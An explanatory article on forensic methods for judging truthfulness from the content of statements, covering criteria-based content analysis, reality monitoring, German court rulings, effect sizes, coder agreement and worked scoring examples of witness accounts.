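# Judging truthfulness from the content of a statement: forensic methods and their use on text written by language models

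## What the analysis of a statement is meant to decide

In statement analysis, a branch of forensic psychology, an assessor judges from the content of an account whether the narrator experienced the events in it. The assessor works from a transcript or written text and ignores the narrator's gaze, voice and posture. Courts and police use the method mostly when a case rests on one person's word, especially in allegations of child sexual abuse. Language models can now produce similar first-person accounts that are not based on the experience of any witness.

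Suppose a woman tells a police officer the following:

> On Tuesday I left my bicycle outside the library in Mill Street. When I came out, at about seven, a man in a green jacket was cutting through the lock. I shouted at him. He said, "It's my brother's," and rode off towards the station.

An officer can ask whether the person giving a statement experienced the event, whether she believes her account, and whether the account is true. Usually all three answers are yes and nobody needs to separate the questions, but the answers differ when something has gone wrong.

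| What lies behind the account | Did she experience the event? | Does she believe the account? | Is the account true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful report: she saw the theft as she describes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie: she sold the bicycle and wants the insurance money | No | No | No |
| Honest mistake: she saw the theft, but the jacket was grey | Yes | Yes | Not on the jacket |
| Sincere false memory: a flatmate borrowed the bicycle, and after many questions about a thief she came to remember one | No | Yes | No |

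A method that detects lived experience should pass the account with the grey jacket, since the woman was there, but the police may still pursue the wrong man because of it. Lies do not fit the table perfectly either. If a thief took the bicycle from its buyer that same evening, outside the same library, parts of the invented story would be true by accident. Or the woman might describe a theft she saw last year and say it happened on Tuesday. Much of her account would then come from real memory, and it would be false only as an account of what happened to this bicycle.

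In BGH (1999), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an expert assesses whether particular statements about a particular event are accurate, that is, whether they correspond to something the witness actually experienced, rather than whether the witness is generally trustworthy. This definition ties truth to experience, but the case shows how a statement could be based on real experience and still be partly false. A regional court had convicted a man of abusing his adoptive daughter, relying on a psychologist who found the girl's statements credible. The psychologist had considered a deliberate false accusation and suggestion by other people. She had not considered that the girl might have suffered real abuse, filled gaps in her memory for the sake of consistency, and so accused the man of more than he had done. The Federal Court overturned the conviction because the lower court had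 refused a second expert without answering the defence's detailed criticism of the first.

### Origins in German courts

William Stern, a German psychologist, testified in cases of alleged child sexual abuse as early as 1903. He also started the first scientific journal for research on testimony, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. With Otto Lipmann he established *Aussagepsychologie*, the psychology of report, which involved lawyers and teachers and tested people's reports in laboratories and after staged events. *Psychology of Eyewitness Testimony in Germany in the 20th Century* recounts that Stern and Lipmann faced strong rivalry from psychiatrists when they appeared in court. It also finds the same concerns in every period: the accuracy of testimony, its openness to suggestion, and deliberate distortion in false accusations, which correspond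 to the honest mistake, the false memory and the lie.

Early researchers did not always distinguish false statements that a witness believed from those the witness did not believe. In 1911 the Belgian psychologist Julien Varendonck testified in a murder trial in which the prosecution depended on children's evidence. He presented his own research on children's suggestibility, and the jury found the defendant not guilty. According to The Psychologist, this research confounded social with cognitive suggestibility, so it could not distinguish a child who went along with an adult from a child whose memory had changed. Only the second child believes the account.

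The practice gained a legal basis in Germany on 14 December 1954, when the Federal Court of Justice ruled that in suitable cases courts must call in experts to judge children's statements, because experts have means of knowledge that a court cannot have. The ruling appeared in a law journal in 1955, which is probably why some accounts date the practice from that year. Austria's Supreme Court adopted the rule in OGH (1966). That court later narrowed the duty, holding in 1969 that a court with no doubts about a child's statement need not call an expert, and in 1980 that such doubts must rest on concrete circumstances and not on the bare possibility of a false statement.

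The German ruling brought psychologists a steady supply of cases, and several drew up private lists of features they had come to associate with genuine accounts. In 1967 Udo Undeutsch, one of these psychologists, stated the idea behind the lists, which is that truthful and fabricated accounts differ in content and quality. Psychologists now call this the Undeutsch hypothesis. In the 1980s Günter Köhnken and Max Steller merged the lists into the 19 criteria of criteria-based content analysis.

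Köhnken himself raised the main objection to the hypothesis in 1990. Undeutsch had generalised from practitioners' experience rather than from a theory, so his claim predicted no specific difference that a study could test. It also had no stated limits. If a six-year-old gives a four-sentence account with hardly any detail, the hypothesis gives no way to decide whether the child's age and the shortness of the account excuse the lack of detail. Researchers later proposed theoretical reasons for the hypothesis, two of which have lasted.

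### Why the content might differ

One reason is that a truthful witness reconstructs an event from what they perceived, while a liar constructs one from general knowledge of how such events go. A liar can work out from general knowledge that a bicycle thief cuts the lock and rides away, but is much less likely to come up with the odd remark about a brother. The BGH followed this reasoning when it listed contents that a liar would rarely produce, among them incidental details, actions that someone starts and breaks off, unexpected complications, and accurate descriptions of things the witness did not understand. Inventing a complex event is also mentally demanding, and keeping it consistent over months of questioning is harder. The argument is weaker when the liar has lived through something similar, because they can then take details from a real memory.

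The other reason is that liars strategically leave out whatever they think would make them seem dishonest. If they believe that memory gaps, self-corrections or admissions of fault sound suspicious, they will avoid them. They also have reason to avoid details that independent evidence could contradict. Truthful witnesses want to be believed too, but they have less to hide and are more likely to admit memory gaps or faults and correct themselves. This explanation depends on what liars believe sounds credible, which can change. A liar who learns that assessors treat self-corrections as a good sign can add some, but learning the theory of memory does not by itself enable them to invent a convincing complication in the story.

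Both explanations describe a narrator who knows the account is invented. They do not apply to a child who has unknowingly shaped a story to fit an adult questioner's expectations and now believes it, because that child does not have to invent on purpose or manage an impression. The BGH concluded that content criteria are unsuited to distinguishing a true statement from a suggested one. The two explanations therefore give a reason to expect a visible difference for only one of the errors in the table, the lie.

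### Measuring the difference

To test whether a content cue works, researchers need ground truth, which means knowing from a source other than the account itself whether each account is true. In a laboratory, they create it by asking some people to describe an event they lived through and others to make one up. This compares truthful reports with lies but leaves out honest mistakes and false memories. In real cases, researchers have to rely on other evidence to establish the facts, and errors in that step distort the result. Suppose true accounts contain 22 details on average and false ones 20. If researchers misclassify one in five of each kind, the accounts labeled true will average 21.6 details and those labeled false 20.4, which reduces the measured difference from 2 details to 1.2.

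Once accounts have been correctly sorted into true and false, the effect size, d, measures how far apart the two groups' scores are. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores within a group. Suppose three true accounts contain 9, 7 and 4 details, and three false ones contain 8, 5 and 3. The averages are 6.67 and 5.33, a difference of about 1.33. The standard deviation is about 2.5 in each group, so d is about 0.53.

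The AUC (area under the curve) for a cue such as the number of details is calculated by comparing each true account with each false one. Three true and three false accounts make nine pairs, and if the true account has more details in six of them, the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. A cue with no value would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect cue would have an AUC of 1. Six accounts are too few to establish anything, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

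If the scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with equal spread, d and AUC can be converted into each other by AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The two groups' curves then share an area of 2Φ(−d/2).

| Effect size d | Overlap of true and false accounts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96% | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 69% | 0.71 |
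| 1.00 | 62% | 0.76 |

Most cues to lying belong in the top row. *Cues to deception* (2003), a review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found a median effect size of about 0.10. With equal numbers of true and false accounts, the best possible cut-off on a cue of that strength sorts 52 in every 100 correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. Later papers differ on how many cues were used to calculate the median. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, give 88. The review's abstract confirms the total of 158, and the 88 may be only the cues with enough separate estimates to average.

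The median covers every kind of behaviour in the review, and only a handful of the studies examined the aspects of content that matter here, so it doesn't settle whether content analysis works. In those few studies the direction of the results was encouraging, with liars less forthcoming than truth tellers and their stories containing fewer ordinary imperfections and fewer unusual contents. The differences also grew when people had a strong motive to succeed, especially one tied to their identity rather than to money. That gives some reason to expect stronger cues outside the laboratory, where more is at stake.

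People who judge by intuition do little better than the typical cue. Verschuere and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from 24,483 people whose accuracy was only four percentage points above guessing, and argue that this is partly because judges attend to too many weak cues at once. In two of their experiments, 338 people recruited online judged true and false alibis from a set of 64. Some judged freely whether the writer was lying, while others rated only how detailed the alibi was, or only how far someone could check it. When the ratings for each alibi were averaged, free judgement gave AUCs of 0.53 and 0.61, neither reliably above chance, and the single-cue ratings gave 0.71 to 0.75. Averaging cancels much of the judges' individual error, so a lone assessor should expect to do less well.

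The same experiments show why readers should check what an effect size is divided by. Verschuere and colleagues report a d of 1.11 for ratings of detail, which would convert to an AUC of 0.78 by the method above, but the AUCs they measured were 0.71 and 0.72. Their d is the average gap between ratings of true and false alibis, divided by how much that gap varied between judges. It therefore measures how consistently judges rated the true alibis higher, rather than how far apart the two groups of accounts were.

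Small studies produce erratic estimates, and if journals mostly publish the large ones, the published average will exceed the real difference. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a later paper that combined existing data with computer simulations, argues that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many reported effects. A cue whose large effect comes from only two or three small studies therefore deserves less trust than its d suggests.

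### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text. During training, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that its predictions better match the actual text. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. To write, the program uses the text so far, including the user's request, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the passage is complete.

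## Scoring a witness account with criteria-based content analysis

Criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) needs a human narrator whom an assessor can interview and whose circumstances can be investigated. It is one step in statement validity assessment (SVA). The assessor studies the case file, interviews the witness, transcribes the interview, scores the transcript with CBCA and looks for other explanations of the score before reaching a conclusion. *Criteria-based Statement Analysis* (Steller and Köhnken, 1989) describes the German practice as an analysis of the witness's individual characteristics, her possible motives for a false accusation, and the content of her statement.

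### Starting from the assumption that the statement is untrue

The assessor begins by reading the case file and asking how the statement could have come about if it were not based on experience. Suppose a cyclist tells the police that a van knocked her down, and the driver's insurer doubts her. She might have invented the collision for the compensation, fallen off by herself and added the van later, or told a friend's accident as her own. Each possibility calls for different questions, so the assessor has to identify the possibilities before the interview.

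The BGH made this a requirement in 1999, when it set minimum standards for experts who assess statements. The expert first assumes that the statement is untrue, which the court called the null hypothesis. She then forms hypotheses about how an untrue statement could have arisen and gathers facts that could contradict them. She only has to consider explanations that look realistic on the evidence so far. If the facts no longer fit any of these hypotheses, she rejects the assumption of untruth and accepts that the witness experienced the event. In her report, she has to name each hypothesis and the method she used to test it, so that another expert can check her reasoning.

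Under this rule, an expert who cannot exclude invention has failed to reject the null hypothesis that the statement is untrue, but she has not shown that the witness invented anything. Fegert, Gerke and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Der Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ging bei der Bewertung der Treffsicherheit der Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung von falschen Prämissen aus* and argue that courts have turned a way of thinking into something like a rule of evidence. They had already criticised the 1999 ruling in *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, an expert report for Germany's Independent Commissioner for Child Sexual Abuse Issues, which describes the ruling as still the foundation of German case law. Their starting point was that survivors of abuse take the null hypothesis as a sign that the expert distrusts them.

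Renate Volbert and colleagues, who defend the method, concede that the term can mislead and that experts could avoid it when explaining the procedure to a witness. They keep the reasoning behind it because it guards against accepting a false accusation, which fits the presumption of innocence. Fegert and colleagues reply that this presumption applies to the verdict as a whole, not to the weighing of a single piece of evidence. They also cite a warning from Fiedler and Schmid, two psychologists who advised the court in 1999. In experiments, people tended to judge the same statement false if they were testing whether it was a lie and true if they were testing whether it was true. An expert who starts from disbelief may therefore look harder for signs that an account was invented than for signs that it was experienced.

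### The interview and the transcript

The assessor begins the interview by asking for a free account, such as "Tell me everything that happened," and asks about particulars afterwards. A free account lets the witness jump about in time, correct herself or mention something nobody would have asked about, and several criteria depend on this. If the assessor instead asks a closed question, such as whether the van was white, and the cyclist says yes, the transcript gains a detail that she did not supply.

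Craig and colleagues (1999) studied 48 interviews about alleged child sexual abuse in Utah. The interviewers had asked many direct questions, often several at once. Of the children's 6,963 utterances, 6,363 contained none of the criteria. The study cannot show how much of this was due to the questioning, but an assessor who receives such a transcript has little to score.

The BGH expects the expert to make an audio recording, and a video where appropriate, with the witness's consent. In a complex case, it considered analysis impossible without a usable recording, because the expert's memory of the conversation could distort the result. The expert must keep the recording at least until the verdict is final.

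### The 19 criteria

Steller and Köhnken divided the criteria into five groups. In 2014 Volbert and Steller regrouped them by what is thought to produce them. Some criteria reflect memory: the record of a particular episode, memories that depart from how such events usually go, or details the witness did not understand. The others reflect self-presentation and cover things a liar would leave out for fear of looking dishonest. *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) summarises both schemes. The table applies the second scheme in simplified form, with examples from the theft of a phone on a bus.

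| Criterion | Example | Supposed source |
|---|---|---|
| **General characteristics** | | |
| 1. Logical structure | The thief leaves by the door he was standing beside | Memory: a single real event lies behind all the parts |
| 2. Unstructured production | She starts with the police, goes back to the bus stop, then describes the theft | Memory: recall jumps about, while an invented story is easier to tell in order |
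| 3. Quantity of details | She describes the seat, the bag, his sleeves and the wet floor | Memory: perception supplies more than general knowledge |
| **Specific contents** | | |
| 4. Contextual embedding | "I was on the 43, on my way to evening class." | Memory of the episode |
| 5. Descriptions of interactions | "He leaned over, so I moved my bag, and he moved too." | Memory of the episode |
| 6. Reproduction of conversation | "He said, 'Is anyone sitting here?'" | Memory of the episode |
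| 7. Unexpected complications | "He pulled, but the strap had caught on the armrest." | Memory that departs from the usual course of events |
| **Peculiarities of content** | | |
| 8. Unusual details | "He was carrying a goldfish in a bag." | Memory that departs from the usual course of events |
| 9. Superfluous details | "The driver was eating crisps." | Memory: a liar has no reason to invent it |
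| 10. Details misunderstood | A child says a man sniffing glue was "warming his face" | Memory of something the witness did not understand |
| 11. Related external associations | "He told me about a phone he'd taken the week before." | Memory of the episode |
| 12. Own mental state | "I thought, don't cry in front of him." | Memory of the episode |
| 13. Perpetrator's mental state | "He looked ashamed when the old man shouted." | Memory of the episode |
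| **Motivation-related contents** | | |
| 14. Spontaneous corrections | "It was upstairs. No, downstairs, by the doors." | Self-presentation: a liar fears that it looks like poor memory |
| 15. Admitting lack of memory | "I can't remember if he had a hat." | Self-presentation: a liar fears that it looks like poor memory |
| 16. Raising doubts about one's own testimony | "I know it sounds odd that I didn't shout." | Self-presentation: a liar avoids inviting disbelief |
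| 17. Self-deprecation | "I'd left it on my lap, which was silly." | Self-presentation: a liar avoids taking blame |
| 18. Pardoning the perpetrator | "He was probably desperate." | Self-presentation: a liar avoids weakening the accusation |
| **Offence-specific elements** | | |
| 19. Details characteristic of the offence | "He asked me the time first, so I got the phone out." | Memory: investigators know the pattern, but most people do not |

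Criterion 15 treats a witness's admission that she has forgotten something as a sign of truthfulness. A truthful witness who cannot recall the colour of a van may well say so, while a liar who made up the van can just as easily make up its colour.

In a Scottish experiment that Siegfried Sporer reported in 1998, 72 trainee officers described an overnight military exercise that only half of them had attended. The true accounts scored significantly higher than the invented ones on only four criteria, one of which was admitting lack of memory. But a bare "I don't know" in reply to an awkward question deserves little weight, because it is also the easiest way to avoid answering.

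### Scoring two accounts of an accident

The cyclist might answer the assessor's opening request like this:

> It was Thursday, because I was coming back from my mother's. I'd stopped at the lights in Harbour Road and the van behind me hooted. No, the hooting was afterwards. The lights changed, I pushed off, and I was on the ground. I never saw it hit me. My oranges had rolled across the road, and a woman picked them all up before she asked how I was. The driver said, "You came from nowhere," and I said I'd been in front of him for a minute. He'd gone white. I think he was more scared than me. I couldn't stand up because my coat had got wound into the chain. I don't remember what colour the van was. The ambulance man kept pressing my fingernail and staring at it. I felt stupid, mostly. I hadn't got my lights on, so it's partly my fault, and the sun was in his eyes.

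Or she might answer like this:

> I was cycling home on Thursday at about half past five. I stopped at the traffic lights in Harbour Road. When they turned green I started to cycle. A white van came from behind and drove into me. I fell off my bicycle and hurt my leg. I was very shocked. The driver got out and we talked about what had happened. Then somebody called an ambulance and it took me to hospital. The driver was going too fast and was not paying attention.

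Two coders score each criterion as present (1) or absent (0). Each pair of numbers gives the first coder's score, then the second's.

| Criterion | Long account | Short account | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logical structure | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Neither account contradicts itself |
| 2. Unstructured production | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | The second coder thinks one misplaced hoot is too little disorder |
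| 3. Quantity of details | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | The short account gives only the main events |
| 4. Contextual embedding | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Both give a day and a street |
| 5. Interactions | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | The second coder accepts "we talked" as an interaction |
| 6. Conversation | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Only the long account reports the driver's words |
| 7. Unexpected complications | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | The coat caught in the chain |
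| 8. Unusual details | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | The first coder files the woman with the oranges here |
| 9. Superfluous details | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | The second coder files her here |
| 10. Details misunderstood | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Pressing a nail tests circulation; the second coder wants a wrong interpretation, and the cyclist offers none |
| 11. External associations | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| 12. Own mental state | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | The second coder treats "very shocked" as a stock phrase |
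| 13. Other person's mental state | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | The second coder counts "not paying attention" |
| 14. Spontaneous corrections | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | The hooting |
| 15. Admitting lack of memory | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | The colour of the van |
| 16. Raising doubts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| 17. Self-deprecation | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Cycling without lights |
| 18. Pardoning | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | The second coder hears the low sun as an excuse for the driver, the first as a fact |
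| 19. Offence-specific elements | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | The second coder thinks people struck from behind typically see nothing; the first knows of no agreed list for road accidents |
| **Total** | **14, 14** | **3, 4** | |

The coders disagree on six of the 19 criteria for the long account but reach the same total. This is partly luck and partly because both noticed the woman with the oranges but scored her under different criteria, which lowers their agreement on two criteria without changing the total.

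### How far real coders agree

*Can credibility criteria be assessed reliably?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2017) combined 82 tests of agreement between coders. An earlier version of the work, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015), took its 82 tests from 52 English-language and 22 German-language studies. Agreement was acceptable for most criteria on every measure except Cohen's kappa. It also varied widely between studies, depending on the research design, the coders' training, the rating scale and, for some criteria, how often they occurred.

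When a criterion is rare, coders can agree often and still get a low kappa. Suppose two coders read 100 statements, each finds a misunderstood detail in five of them, and they pick the same statement only twice. They agree on those two and on the 92 where neither found anything, which is 94 per cent agreement. But two coders who each ticked five statements at random would agree on 90.5 per cent on average. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. The coders agree mostly on statements where neither found the detail, and on only two of the eight where at least one did, which are the cases where the criterion might matter.

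In field data from Geneva, raters also agreed more on totals than on single criteria, as the two coders above did. For *A call to improve the validity of criterion-based content analysis (CBCA)* (2016), Ida Welle and colleagues had two psychologists and a psychiatrist, all experienced with the method, score 60 children's statements about sexual abuse. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when differences between scores come from the raters and near 1 when they come from the statements. It was 0.76 for the total and no higher than 0.75 for any single criterion. Six criteria fell between 0.20 and 0.39, and two others, unusual details and offence-specific elements, were virtually zero.

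In *Child Sexual Abuse Allegations* (1993), Anson, Golding and Gully had trained raters score 23 videotaped interviews with children whose abusers had fully confessed. The study classed the reliability of some criteria as "inadequate." In *Inter-rater Reliability of Criteria-Based Content Analysis of Children's Statements of Abuse* (2015), three raters scored 95 statements and agreed more closely on the total criteria score than on their overall evaluation. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters rank the statements, was 0.84 for the total score and 0.65 for the evaluation.

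Coders may also agree on the total partly because of the account's length, since a longer account gives every coder more to mark. In a study of traffic accidents that Susanna Niehaus published in 2001, the accounts of children who had been in an accident averaged 1,003 words, compared with 435 for children who made one up. The long account of Harbour Road likewise gives coders more to mark than the short one.

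### Adding the criteria up

The BGH accepted that each criterion on its own does little better than chance. It relied on the whole set being stronger, because the errors of the separate criteria partly cancel when an expert considers them together. The argument is sound if the errors are largely independent. Suppose k criteria each separate true from false accounts by an effect size d, and any two of them correlate at r among accounts of the same kind. Their sum then separates the accounts by

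d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Amado and colleagues found an average d of 0.25 per criterion in adults' accounts. Nineteen uncorrelated criteria of that strength would give a total d of 1.09. If the criteria correlated at 0.5, for example because talkative people score higher on all of them, the total d would be only 0.34. At the Scottish study's average correlation of 0.13, it would be 0.60. The Scottish criteria did slightly better, averaging 0.28 each, and 17 of them together gave 0.78.

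Fegert and colleagues object that the court combined two incompatible kinds of reasoning. In the first, an expert adds up many indicators to reach a probability, and their errors cancel. In the second, she tests the assumption of untruth by trying to exclude explanations one at a time, and if she cannot exclude one, excluding the others does not make up for it. They add that Fiedler and Schmid, whose report the court followed on this point, had said that nobody had studied the principle that errors cancel in a forensic setting.

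Hauch and colleagues discourage using summary scores, even though coders agree best on totals. One reason for caution is that a sum gives every criterion the same weight. A child's accurate description of something she did not understand may be strong evidence that she saw it, but it adds no more to the total than naming the day of the week.

No study has established how many criteria are enough. The BGH ruled out thresholds and held that even a single criterion may suffice in a particular case. Experts may nevertheless rely on counting in practice. Steck and colleagues (2010) examined 138 expert reports on sexual abuse allegations from a large organisation of forensic experts in Munich. Statements that the experts called credible contained 10.0 criteria on average and the others 2.5, and a cut-off of six reproduced all but four of the experts' conclusions. Nobody knew which statements were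 true, so these figures do not support six as a cut-off. The count may have largely decided the experts' conclusions, or experts who already believed a witness may have found more criteria in her statement.

### The validity checklist

After scoring, the assessor checks a list of other factors that could have raised or lowered the score. The first is what this witness could have produced without the experience. The BGH calls this an analysis of competence, and it covers her intelligence, her verbal ability, her knowledge of that kind of event, and any similar event she has lived through. Oberlader and colleagues cite experiments in which familiarity with an event affected CBCA scores more than whether the account was true. When Schubert (1999) asked 25 people in a German town to describe a driving test they had never taken, only 32 per cent said afterwards that they had invented it freely.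 The rest had borrowed from friends, relatives or the media.

An assessor can test competence by asking the witness to invent a story and seeing whether it sounds as realistic as her statement. The court accepted this as an established technique but thought it gave the expert little information when the statement lacked detail. The court gave no weight to interpreting children's drawings or their play with anatomical dolls.

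The assessor also traces how the statement came about: whom the witness first told, what that person asked, and how the account changed. This matters most where someone may have suggested the event to her, because the criteria cannot detect suggestion. If she has given several statements, the assessor compares them for contradictions, additions and omissions, bearing in mind that ordinary forgetting explains many of these. Finally, the assessor looks for a motive to accuse. In Harbour Road the compensation is such a motive, but people who have been wronged usually have reasons to be angry, so a motive does not show an accusation to be false, as the court warned.

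The conclusion is therefore relative to the person. Hauch gives the example of Jörg Kachelmann, a German weather presenter whom a former partner accused of rape in 2010. Two forensic psychologists assessed her statement, and both concluded that it was probably not based on real experience. According to press reports, one reason was that she described the decisive events in less detail than she usually gave when telling a story. The court acquitted him in 2011. The same description from a witness who always spoke sparingly might not have raised that doubt.

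Courts differ over whether to admit such conclusions. Oberlader and colleagues describe CBCA as admissible evidence in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, but Boals (2024), in *Is It Science or Storytime?*, finds that American courts still hesitate to admit expert testimony based on the method.

### Low scores, older children and the pull towards belief

The short account of Harbour Road scored 3 or 4, but it could still be true. A witness may say little because they are frightened, have forgotten much or do not want to talk. Some events are also too simple to yield unusual details. The presence of the criteria therefore supports the view that the witness experienced the event, but their absence does not settle whether the witness did.

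Older children tend to score higher, whether or not they are telling the truth. In the Utah study, children aged 10 to 16 produced more criteria than younger ones, with an effect size of 1.11, while the effect size for confirmed versus doubtful cases was 0.59, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Among 98 Israeli children aged 4 to 13, Lamb and colleagues (1997) found a correlation of 0.40 between age and score, although age was unrelated to how plausible other evidence made the allegation. A study of 31 English children found almost no relation between age and score. In Geneva, however, Welle and colleagues found that age had the strongest effect in unconfirmed cases, and that the statements their raters judged credible came more often from older children. An assessor who ignores age will tend to disbelieve small children and to believe teenagers too easily.

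All 19 criteria count towards truth, so an assessor who looks for them in a transcript can only find reasons to believe it. In the Scottish study, one rater who had read articles on CBCA and received a short training judged 92 per cent of the true accounts correctly but only 28 per cent of the false ones. Two untrained raters judged 75 per cent of the true accounts and 42 per cent of the false ones correctly. Knowing the criteria made the trained rater more inclined to believe people but hardly more accurate overall. She was only one rater with little training, and a forensic expert should do better, but the risk of believing too readily comes from the list itself. Some researchers have tried adding criteria that count towards lying. Niehaus tested four, and only two showed a significant difference between true and false accounts. The German rule of starting from disbelief counters the tendency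 to believe, though nobody has shown that the two balance.

Köhnken and colleagues, and Volbert and Steller, have answered much of this criticism by saying that CBCA is not a lie detector. They argue that a score measures the quality of a statement and can be interpreted only with the rest of SVA, so an experiment that sorts people into liars and truth tellers by their scores tests the method on a task it was never meant for. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes a low score to mean a lie, but it also makes the assessment rely mostly on the checklist, which depends much more on the expert's judgement than the scoring does.

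### Coached witnesses

Both accounts of someone being hit in Harbour Road are invented. The long one scored 14 because its writer knew the criteria and wrote it to meet them, and a witness could do the same. In an experiment that Aldert Vrij, Wendy Kneller and Samantha Mann published in 2000, liars who had learned about CBCA beforehand scored similarly to truth tellers, while uninformed liars scored lower. The assessor therefore needs to ask what the witness has read about statement analysis and who helped her prepare.

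Learning about the event seems to help a liar less than learning about the criteria. In a Berlin study by Wolf and Steller (1997), 15 women who had never given birth received brochures like those found in gynaecologists' practices and had a week to prepare a convincing account of a birth. Their accounts averaged 1,292 words, compared with 2,388 for those of 15 mothers, and most of the criteria were still significantly stronger in the mothers' accounts. The women could learn from the brochures how a birth usually goes, but a liar can supply that part of a story without them.

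A witness may also learn somebody else's true story. In Niehaus's study, children heard another child's account of a real accident read aloud twice, then retold it. She tested a statistical rule based on her content criteria on accounts that had not been used to fit it. The rule correctly classified 88 per cent of the false accounts but only 63 per cent of the true ones. The false accounts also included freely invented ones, so the 88 per cent is not the detection rate for retellings alone. In about 5 per cent of her sample, the child revealed that the story was another child's, and Niehaus removed those passages before scoring.

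## Scoring sensory and contextual detail with reality monitoring

Reality monitoring (RM) gives an assessor a shorter list of cues, which psychologists took from research on how people check their own memories. Someone who wonders whether they locked the front door may remember the key sticking and the cold handle, and conclude that they did. If they remember only telling themselves to lock it, they may go back and look. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of this process in 1981. Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* being dissatisfied with the view that people fill out their memories from general knowledge, because it did not explain what stops them from believing whatever they make up.

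According to reality monitoring theory, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them, called cognitive operations. Later versions of the theory count emotion as another sign of a perceived event. People weigh these features to decide where a memory came from, and they are sometimes wrong. *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task* (2022) describes two conditions that make errors more likely. A person who imagined something vividly may later remember it with sensory detail, and a person who imagined it without effort may not remember doing so.

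### From one's own memory to another person's words

In 1988 Johnson and colleagues published a 39-item questionnaire on which people rate their own memories. But an assessor has to infer the features of a witness's memory from her words. Two people with equally vivid memories may describe them in very different amounts of detail, so this inference needs its own evidence.

Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, tested reality monitoring with 175 students who watched slides of a traffic accident. For 90 of them, one slide showed a give-way sign. The other 85 saw the same junction without the sign and later answered a question that mentioned one. When asked, 68 students from the first group and 21 from the second said they had seen the sign, and described it. Two raters found sensory properties such as colour in 41 per cent of the real descriptions and 19 per cent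 of the suggested ones. The suggested descriptions more often referred to the student's own thoughts (29 per cent, against 3 per cent of the real ones) and more often included hedges such as "I think" (38 per cent against 12). Mentions of the sign's location did not distinguish the groups.

The features in the theory appear in people's words, but only weakly. More than half of the real descriptions mentioned no sensory property. Untrained judges who read such descriptions did only slightly better than chance, although they improved when Schooler and colleagues told them what to look for.

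The 21 students believed they had seen the sign, whereas a liar knows where the story came from and can leave out any reasoning that went into it. When Alonso-Quecuty applied the theory to deliberate lies in 1992, she had to assume that an invented story still has the features of an imagined memory even when its narrator is choosing what to say. That assumption fails for a liar who describes a real event and changes only the day. Retelling may also weaken the assumption. A liar who pictures an invented scene before every interview may add sensory detail, while an honest witness who has gone over the event many times may add explanations she did not think of at the time.

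### The criteria and a scored passage

Researchers have never agreed on one list of RM criteria. Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, trace several versions, including eight criteria that Sporer and Küpper derived from the questionnaire answers of 100 people and a set of four that Vrij and colleagues proposed in 2004: visual, auditory, spatial and temporal details. Suppose a waiter gives the police this account:

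> On Saturday, just after ten, I was stacking chairs at the back of the café when I heard glass break. A man in a red cap was kneeling on the counter with one arm in the till. The kettle was whistling. I was terrified. About a minute later he ran out past the fridges. He must have known the till was full, because we only go to the bank on Mondays.

The table applies the eight criteria and gives the closest equivalent in criteria-based content analysis (CBCA).

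| RM criterion | In the waiter's account | Closest CBCA criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Vivid, with no vague stretches | Quantity of details |
| Sensory information | Sights: the red cap, the kneeling, the arm in the till. Sounds: the glass, the kettle | Quantity of details |
| Spatial information | At the back of the café, on the counter, past the fridges | Contextual embedding |
| Time information | Saturday, just after ten, about a minute later | Contextual embedding |
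| Emotion | "I was terrified" | Own mental state |
| Reconstructability | A reader could act out the scene in order | Logical structure |
| Realism | Nothing in it is implausible | Logical structure |
| Cognitive operations (count towards lying) | "He must have known the till was full, because..." | None that counts towards lying |

On the four-category list, the account contains three visual, two auditory, three spatial and three temporal details, for a total of 11. Another coder might count "in the till" as a place or "stacking chairs" as a sight, so coders need a fixed rule for what counts as one detail before they can compare totals.

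Both RM and CBCA give credit for plentiful detail, a setting in time and place, and a coherent story. RM lacks many of the other CBCA criteria, such as unexpected complications, details the witness misunderstood, self-corrections and admissions of fault. The waiter's account contains none of these, so it would score poorly on much of CBCA, though it would score well on RM.

The methods can also conflict. CBCA counts a witness's report of her own thoughts in favour of her account, while an RM coder may mark the same sentence as a cognitive operation and count it against her. Similarly, CBCA treats admitting a gap in memory as a sign of truth, but in the experiment with the give-way sign, hedging was more common when the memory was false.

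*Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues, 2025) describes RM as quicker to apply than CBCA and less dependent on the coder's judgement. Neither method has an established score above which an assessor should accept an account as true.

### Results for each criterion

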